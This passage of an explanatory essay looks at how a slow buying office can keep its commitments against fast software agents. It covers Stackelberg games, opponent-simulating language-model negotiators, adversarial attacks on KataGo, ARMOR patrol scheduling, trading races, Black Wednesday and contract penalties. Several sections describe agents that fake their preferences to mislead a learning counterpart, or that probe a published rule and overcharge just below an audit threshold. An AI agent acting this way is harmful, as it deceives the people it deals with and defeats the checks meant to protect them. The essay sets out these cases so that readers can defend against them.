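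In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis to any game between a leader and a follower with a finite list of actions. They prove that the follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever the follower did, but nothing worse for the leader. A computer can quickly find the best aims for the follower to fake, and the follower's replies are consistent with those aims, so the leader can't detect the lie by looking for contradictions.

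The guaranteed level protects the guard's employer, which never loses more than 0.5 on average, but it doesn't protect the buying office, because a seller can refuse every price and leave the office with nothing. An agent with a cost of 100 could therefore act as if its cost were 199, and an office that trusted this behavior would gain 1.

These results leave out the losses from lying while the leader is still learning. A seller that pretends to have a cost of 199 has to turn down every contract below that price until the office gives in. If that takes a year, the seller may well prefer to deal honestly.

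### Making a false preference unprofitable

Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit to how it will use what it learns. Suppose the defender knows that A is worth either 3 or 1 to the attacker. If the attacker behaves as if A were worth 3, the defender guards A 74% of the time and B 26%. If the attacker behaves as if A were worth 1, the defender guards A 50% of the time, B 49%, and neither 1%.

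The idle time makes B the slightly better target for an attacker that values both equally. An attacker that falsely claims to do so must therefore attack B to be believed, and gains only 0.51. It now does better by revealing its true aims and attacking A, where it gains 0.78, and the defender's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.26. Against an attacker that really does value both targets equally, the policy increases the defender's loss by only 0.01.

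The policy is easy to write by hand when there are only two possibilities. An attacker that can imitate any value could pretend that A is worth 1.1, which neither case covers. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a longer list of possible attackers and a rougher method for cases where the defender can't list them. Both methods assume that the attacker keeps acting as if its pretended values were real. An attacker that instead attacked A would gain 1.5 on average but reveal that it had lied.

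A slow party can also protect itself by using what it learns only after a delay. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a follower that values each round at a fraction γ of the round before. If the leader waits D rounds before reacting to a reply, the follower will never sacrifice more in the current round than

γ^D / (1 − γ)

times the most it could earn in a single round.

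Suppose the office buys every week, each contract creates a surplus of 100, and the agent values each contract at 90% of the previous one. If the office uses only results that are at least 50 weeks old, the agent will give up at most about 5 to mislead it. A yearly review that includes last week's results protects the office less, because the agent could refuse a contract in the final week and raise the price almost at once. If the agent is more patient and values each contract at 99% of the previous one, the office would need to wait about 750 weeks, or more than 14 years, to get the same protection as the 50-week delay.

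Waiting also delays learning. Haghtalab and colleagues found a method for setting prices under unknown demand in which the delay adds a limited loss that depends on the follower's patience, instead of multiplying the whole loss from learning. An office can avoid the problem more simply by using information that the agent doesn't control, such as the prices other suppliers accept.

False preferences may do less harm on average than these examples suggest. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu et al., 2019) found that in randomly generated games, a leader who believed everything usually did almost as well as one facing honest followers. The leader's losses grew with the number of types the follower could imitate. Deception can even help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to, a follower that pretends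 to enjoy cooperating can persuade the leader to cooperate too. Deception is much less likely to help the leader in negotiations over price alone, because whatever one side gains on the price, the other loses.

### Agents that simulate their counterpart

An agent can exploit a rule only if it works out how the rule responds. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built language-model negotiators that do this during the talks, in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. At each turn, the agent generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. A second model, given the earlier negotiations, imitates the counterpart, and the agent plays out the rest of the talks against it five times. The agent then sends the message that led to the best result.

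The researchers tested the method in two games that the same pair of agents played repeatedly. In one, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargained over an item. In the other, the two sides traded resources they valued differently. The counterparts ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and could also learn from earlier rounds.

| Model | Improvement as buyer | Improvement as seller |
|---|---|---|
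| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 | 10.0 | 18.5 |

The improvements are relative to the same model without the method. Liu and colleagues don't give a unit for them, so they are better for comparing methods than for estimating how much money an agent would gain. In 11 of 12 comparisons across both games, simulation beat every alternative the researchers tried with these models, although some margins were tiny. Without such help, the models learned little from experience. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained 20 times, their results at the end were mostly similar to those at the start. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may adapt better without help.

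None of the counterparts in the experiment had committed to a fixed rule, so the results don't show how much an agent can gain by exploiting one. A published rule should be easier to simulate, though. Liu and colleagues prove that when an agent plans against a simulated counterpart, its loss is at most the sum of the errors in the simulation's predicted replies. If the agent can read the counterpart's rule, those errors are zero.

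The slow party still benefits from an opponent's accurate prediction when its rule is a binding final offer. But if the rule is a payment system that blocks only overcharges above a threshold of 10, an agent that simulates the system will find that it can overcharge by 9.9.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no single way of negotiating is best against every possible opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that agrees to a deal only if it receives one particular message, like a password. An office is unlikely to meet such an opponent, so the theorem is a weak argument against fixed terms.

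### Practising against a fixed program

An opponent that can practise against a fixed rule may find weaknesses its author did not foresee. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

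Human amateurs could beat the attacker at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and used it to beat a top Go program without computer help during the games.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were again variations on the ring.

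A price limit has far fewer possible settings than Go has positions, so a simple rule has fewer hidden weaknesses than a Go program. The attacker in the Go case also needed a huge number of practice games. An office that signs one contract a month gives a seller very little practice, but if the office uses a delegate that anyone can buy, the seller can practice against its own copy as often as it likes. The office should therefore keep the binding limits simple enough to check completely, and place them outside the delegate.

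### Known odds and a hidden draw

Secrecy protects a rule only until an opponent has probed it enough to work it out. A mixed commitment, which selects among responses at random with set probabilities, lasts longer because it works even if the opponent knows those probabilities.

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this idea in 2007 with a program called ARMOR. It scheduled vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. Officers who plan patrols by hand tend to fall into patterns, and someone watching the airport can learn them.

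James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues described the system in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008). Police experts estimated what an attack on each target would be worth to an attacker and how much harm it would do. The program modelled the problem as a game in which the police lead and the attacker follows, with several possible types of attacker. Conitzer and Sandholm identified this version of the problem as computationally hard. ARMOR solved it with an algorithm called DOBSS, which combines the calculations for all attacker types into a single optimisation problem. The program then drew a schedule from the resulting probabilities, and officers could adjust it.

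The probabilities were higher for the more valuable targets. In the game with one guard, for example, guarding A 75% of the time halves the defender's loss compared with dividing the time equally. Because the police supplied ARMOR's figures, an attacker couldn't distort them by behaving as if it had different aims, though the figures could still be wrong.

In the developers' model, ARMOR's schedules did better than ones that treated all targets alike. This shows that the algorithm worked, but the comparison used the same kind of estimates that had produced the schedules. Pita and colleagues later had people play an attacker choosing among eight guarded gates. The players often failed to pick their best target, and schedules that allowed for such mistakes protected the gates better than schedules designed for a perfect opponent. A software agent might make fewer of these mistakes.

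Officers' approval of ARMOR and the guns and drugs found at checkpoints don't show whether the system deterred terrorists. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that several years without one would be likely under almost any schedule, and nobody can observe what would have happened in Los Angeles without ARMOR.

The buying office can measure its results more easily, because overcharges are common and an audit finds them. Suppose its staff can fully check one invoice an hour and the agent sends sixty. If the staff pick one at random after the invoices arrive, an overcharge has a 59 in 60 chance of going unchecked, so the fine has to be more than 59 times the overcharge to deter it. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties so far out of proportion to the harm. If the office limits the agent to six invoices an hour, the staff can check one in six, and a fine of slightly more than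 five times the overcharge is enough.

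## When circumstances change before the rule does

The sixth condition is that the terms still fit when they are applied. Suppose the office needs a standard component that sells everywhere for 150, and it binds itself to buy from any seller at 150 for the next month. By the next morning, the market price has moved to either 140 or 160, with equal probability. At 160, no seller comes to the office. At 140, an agent buys one elsewhere and sells it to the office within a minute for 150. The office overpays by 10 in one case and saves nothing in the other, so it loses 5 per unit on average, even though the average market price hasn't changed.

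### A standing offer is a free option

An option is the right, but not the duty, to trade at a fixed price. Investors normally pay for options, but the office has given one away. Copeland and Galai's *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* describes a share dealer's posted prices the same way. A dealer who offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one gives better-informed traders two options, one to sell and one to buy. The dealer loses money to those traders and earns it back from customers who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. The gap between the two prices has to cover the loss, so it widens when share prices become more volatile.

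The option is worth more the longer the offer stands. If the component's price moves up or down at random by about 5 a day, the right to sell it to the office at 150 is worth about 2 per unit over one day, 10 over 25 days and 20 over 100 days. (The value is about 0.4 times the daily movement times the square root of the number of days.)

A fast seller gains more from the option than a slow one. If the market price dips to 140 for half an hour, an agent can buy and resell several times before the price recovers, while the office needs an hour to withdraw its offer.

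A price ceiling gives away less than a standing offer. The ceiling of 150 stops the office from paying more, but it doesn't oblige the office to pay 150 when the market price is 120. Its weakness is that it blocks a worthwhile contract if the seller's cost rises above 150.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Stock markets offer the best evidence of what fast traders do with outdated offers. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that traders can exploit these offers because exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When public news changes the value of a share, offers already posted become too generous. Their owners try to cancel them while other traders try to accept them. The first message to arrive wins, so someone profits even if everyone sees the news at the same instant.

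Ordinary market records leave out failed attempts, so researchers could not see the losers of these races. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants try to trade on or cancel the same offers almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeds and one fails.

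Shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, averaged 537 races each per day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived close enough together to look like a race. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these shares.

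Traders trying to accept an outdated offer won about 90% of the races, and traders trying to cancel one won the other 10%. The six firms that won most often accounted for about 80% of trading against posted offers, but they had posted only 42% of the offers accepted in races. Slower firms had posted most of the rest.

The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total cost at about 0.5 basis points of trading volume, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. Applied to stock markets worldwide, that rate comes to about $5 billion a year. They also calculate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

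Slow firms keep posting offers even though, in Aquilina and colleagues' model, they lose every race. They cover these losses with what they earn from other customers on the gap between their buying and selling prices. A buying office has no such customers, so it has to allow for the loss in its price, for example by offering 145 instead of 150.

The London figures are more than ten years old and come from a market where anyone could accept an offer. An office with three approved suppliers faces fewer opponents, but it may leave its price unchanged for weeks, while the traders who lost these races were often less than a thousandth of a second late.

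### How long the terms can stand

A slow party can use a simple formula to decide how often to review its terms. Suppose the office gains G per day by committing to a price instead of haggling. Let s be the difference between its fixed price and the price that would now be best, and suppose this difference costs it (b/2)·s² per day, where b measures how sensitive the office is to a wrong price. Because s is squared, the cost grows faster than the error. In the final offers, for example, missing the best price by 10 cost the office 1, and missing it by 30 cost it 9.

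If the best price drifts at random with variance v per day, the average value of s² after t days is v·t. The expected loss on that day is therefore b·v·t/2. It starts at zero and rises steadily, so the average daily loss over a review interval of T days is half its final value, or

b·v·T/4

Commitment is no longer worthwhile when this exceeds G, which happens when T is greater than 4G/(b·v). With G = 10, b = 2 and v = 1, the limit on T is 20 days.

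| Review interval | Average daily loss | Net daily gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 days | 5 | 5 |
| 20 days | 10 | 0 |
| 40 days | 20 | −10 |

If the daily price changes are twice as large, v is four times as large and the limit falls to 5 days.

Each review takes staff time, so constant reviews are not the best choice, even though the table seems to favour them. If a review costs R, the best interval is 2·√(R/(b·v)). At a cost of 8 per review, the office should review every 4 days, for a net gain of 6 a day. If a review costs more than 50, no interval is worthwhile.

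Frequent reviews also weaken the commitment. A seller that expects a better price soon will wait for it, as the Coase conjecture predicts. The earlier calculation gives an expected gain of about 3.4 per contract for an office that can improve its offer every 20 days, compared with 25 for one whose offer is final. The office can avoid much of this loss by applying new terms only to new contracts. A seller that refused the March contract at 150 should not be able to get April's price for it.

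The calculation so far assumes that the agent trades the same amount whatever the price. Suppose the agent also sells the office five extra units on every day when the price is too high, and none when it is too low. The office overpays by s on each of those units. With random price changes, this adds an average of 1.33·√T to the daily loss, and the limit falls from 20 days to about 11. With ten extra units instead of five, the limit is about 6.5 days. The agent can do this without predicting the market, as long as it notices changes before the office does.

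### Britain's exit from the Exchange Rate Mechanism

In October 1990, Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), in which governments kept their currencies within agreed limits against one another. Britain committed to holding the pound above about 2.78 German marks, hoping that a firm link to the mark would bring down inflation, which was then almost 11%.

Conditions changed over the next two years. Germany kept interest rates high to control the inflation that followed reunification, while Britain was in recession and needed lower rates. If the government had cut its rates to suit the economy, the pound would have fallen below the minimum exchange rate it had committed to maintain.

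To defend the floor, the Bank of England had to keep buying pounds at about 2.78 marks, which gave speculators an option to sell at that price. A speculator could borrow pounds, sell them for marks and wait. If the pound held, the main cost was the interest on the loan, which at 15% a year is about 0.3% a week. If the pound fell by 10%, the speculator could buy pounds back more cheaply and repay the loan. The bet was worth making if the chance of such a fall within the week was above about 3%.

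On September 16, 1992, the British government announced that it would raise interest rates from 10% to 12%, and then to 15%. Neither announcement stopped the selling of the pound, and Britain left the ERM that evening. Within weeks the pound was about 10% below its old floor.

The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday* reports that the Bank sold almost $40 billion in foreign currency during August and September. *Britain's Last Currency Crisis* says Britain spent $22 billion of its reserves, possibly because it covers a different period. The final loss was much smaller because the pounds the Bank bought kept most of their value. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts it at £3.3 billion, measured in February 1994. According to Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM*, officials calculated this by comparing the reserves with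 what they would have been worth without the intervention.

These figures don't include the cost of keeping interest rates too high during a recession, which may well have been larger. Inflation, however, had fallen below 4% by the time Britain left. The recession explains some of that fall, so it is hard to say how much the commitment achieved. The commitment had probably brought most of its benefit before September 1992, and by then leaving had become expensive. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that this expense is a key reason governments avoid strong exchange-rate commitments.

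### Pricing programs on Amazon

Rules can also go wrong within days, or within an hour, when software applies them without supervision. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a genetics textbook. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the programs completed roughly one round a day. At that rate, a book listed at $100 would have taken about 52 days to reach $23,698,655.93, where the higher price peaked.

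Each rule was reasonable when the rival's price came from a person. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper, and the second may have planned to fill any order by buying the first seller's copy. Neither had set a maximum. The mistake cost them at most a sale, because nobody has to accept an offer that is too high.

An offer that is too low costs much more. On December 12, 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a program that adjusted prices for sellers on Amazon's British site, cut thousands of items to one penny for about an hour. Shoppers quickly found them and ordered in bulk. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but its warehouses had already shipped some, and individual sellers estimated their losses in the tens of thousands of pounds.

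A seller with 1,000 items that had cost £10 each could lose £9,990 in that hour. A separate program enforcing a minimum price would have prevented the loss. A limit of 20 orders an hour would have reduced it to about £200.

### Terms that follow an outside index

The office can reduce the drift by linking its price to a published index. It might offer to pay 50 above the index price of the seller's main material, so that its offer rises and falls with the seller's cost. If the index accounts for 80% of the variance in the best price, the remaining variance falls from 1 to 0.2, and the longest worthwhile review interval rises from 20 days to 100.

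This does little damage to the office's credibility because the office has no say in how the price changes. However, the publisher must be independent of both sides, and the index must be up to date. If the index appears once a day, an agent that follows the live market can sell to the office whenever yesterday's figure is too high. Fast traders have made money from slow reference prices in this way. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate of £4.2 million a year in potential profits from outdated prices on private British trading venues. The office can reduce the problem by using the first index figure published after the seller accepts.

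An index covers only changes that somebody measures. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives three reasons why contracts that list a response to every event often fail. The parties may not know what could happen. The list can also become unmanageable, since ten events that may or may not occur produce 1,024 combinations. And if only one side can see an event, that side may lie about it. For example, a seller whose price rises when its machine breaks down has a reason to report a breakdown that didn't happen.

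### Expiry dates, limits on volume and delays

An expiry date limits the time in which the price can drift. If the office's offer to buy components lasts 25 days instead of 100, the option it gives away is worth half as much. But the office is free to change its terms afterwards, so a seller that expects a better price may let the offer lapse. The office therefore loses less credibility if the contract is no longer available after that date, for example because it needs the parts by then.

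A limit on volume caps the loss from any one mistake, provided it covers all sellers together. If the office promises to buy no more than 20 units at 150 and the market price falls to 120, it overpays by at most 600. The promise is just as firm for those 20 units, but it is less useful to a seller that needs a larger order before it can invest.

Some exchanges have considered giving the owner of an offer more time to react. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020) describes two designs. An asymmetric speed bump briefly delays orders that would trade on outdated offers, giving the owners a little time to cancel them first. A frequent batch auction collects all orders over a short interval and then trades them at a single price, so traders who want the same outdated offer compete on price instead of speed.

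The office could copy the speed bump by making every acceptance take effect the next day and keeping the right to withdraw until then. But an offer the office can withdraw after the seller accepts it is hardly a commitment, and the seller might reasonably ask for a better price in return for the risk. The office could restrict the right to cases where a published index had moved by more than 5 points since the acceptance.

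The batch auction does less damage to the office's credibility. The office could collect bids until noon each day and buy from the cheapest seller at any price up to 150. If the market price fell to 140, competing sellers would lower their bids towards 140 even if nobody at the office had noticed the change. The method fails when there is only one seller. *Discrete or continuous trading* finds that stock traders' offers in a batch auction can also become outdated if the auction closes before the traders have processed the latest news, and that batch auctions can make trading more expensive.

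### Escape clauses with a penalty

An escape clause allows a party to break its own rule in extreme circumstances, usually with a penalty. Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studies a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker does too little when output suddenly falls. The government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. Dismissal is worth the penalty only in an extreme shock, and the banker then gives way to avoid being dismissed.

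The office's deposit already works as an escape clause. If a factory breakdown makes the contract worth 300 instead of 200, the office could pay anything under 240 and still come out ahead after losing its deposit of 60. The ceiling holds as long as the contract is worth less than 210.

A larger deposit would keep the ceiling firm through bigger changes but would also stop the office from buying when it badly needs the parts. The right size depends on how often the contract's value is likely to pass 210 and on whether the agent would find out, since an agent that learns of the breakdown could demand nearly 240.

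The shocks in Lohmann's model come from outside, but a negotiating opponent may be able to produce one. Suppose the office's rule allows it to pay up to 190 whenever its stock falls below a week's supply. A seller that already supplies the office can deliver late until the stock runs low, then offer the next batch at 190, raising its gain on that batch from 50 to 90. Causing the shortage is profitable if the contract charges the seller less than 40 for late delivery.

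Speculators can make an exchange-rate commitment too harmful for a government to keep. Suppose abandoning the commitment would do the government 100 units of harm through lost reputation. Keeping it does 60 units of harm in normal times, but 130 if the government has to raise interest rates against heavy selling. The government stays if speculators expect it to, because few of them sell, but if they expect it to leave, they sell heavily and it leaves. Either expectation can therefore prove correct. A penalty of 150 for leaving would prevent an attack from succeeding, but it would also trap the government in a genuine crisis where staying did 140 units of harm.

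The office can make its clause harder for the seller to trigger by tying it to something the seller can't influence, such as a published price or a court's declaration of an emergency. It can also remove the seller's reason to trigger it. If the clause allows the office to pay 190 only to a different supplier, the seller that delivered late gains nothing from the shortage. This requires a second supplier that can deliver in time.

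### Paying to withdraw

Sandholm and Lesser propose replacing the list of events with a penalty, fixed in the contract, that either side can pay to withdraw for any reason. They call this a leveled commitment contract, because a higher penalty makes the contract more binding.

In the main example, a buyer and a seller each expect another offer before the work begins. The buyer's alternative price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, averaging 50. The seller's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 110, averaging 55. No fully binding contract suits both, because the buyer won't agree to pay more than 50 and the seller won't take less than 55.

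A contract at 52.5 suits both if the buyer can leave for 30 and the seller for 20. The seller decides first, and neither knows what offer the other has received.

| | Without a contract | With paid withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average cost | 50 | 45.8 |
| Seller's average income | 55 | 61.7 |

Both gain because each can take an unusually good alternative and compensate the other. The buyer leaves if its alternative is below 22.5, which happens 22.5% of the time. The seller leaves only if its alternative is above 87, even though anything above 72.5 would earn it more than the contract price after the penalty. If its alternative is 80, it would keep 60 after paying the penalty, but it averages about 65 by staying because the buyer may withdraw first and pay it 30. Although both sides sometimes keep a contract they would be better off without, Sandholm and Lesser prove that paid withdrawal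 can still beat a fully binding contract.

Speed matters when the two sides decide at about the same time whether to leave the agreement. Each wants to answer last, because a party that hears the other is leaving can claim it meant to stay and then collect the penalty. A fast agent could easily answer last against an office that takes an hour to reply. Sandholm and Lesser propose that both sides exchange encrypted decisions and release the keys only after both decisions have arrived.

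The right to leave is also worth more to a party that hears of new offers sooner, so the office has a reason to ask for a higher penalty on the agent's side. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that penalties could rise over time, so that leaving is cheap just after signing and expensive once the other side has started to rely on the contract.

Paid withdrawal is much less useful for holding a price before the deal, because the office would owe the penalty to the seller, and the seller could waive it in return for a higher price. An office could therefore use its deposit to get the price of 150, then sign a contract with a right of paid withdrawal in case the parts are no longer worth 150 when the seller is ready to make them.
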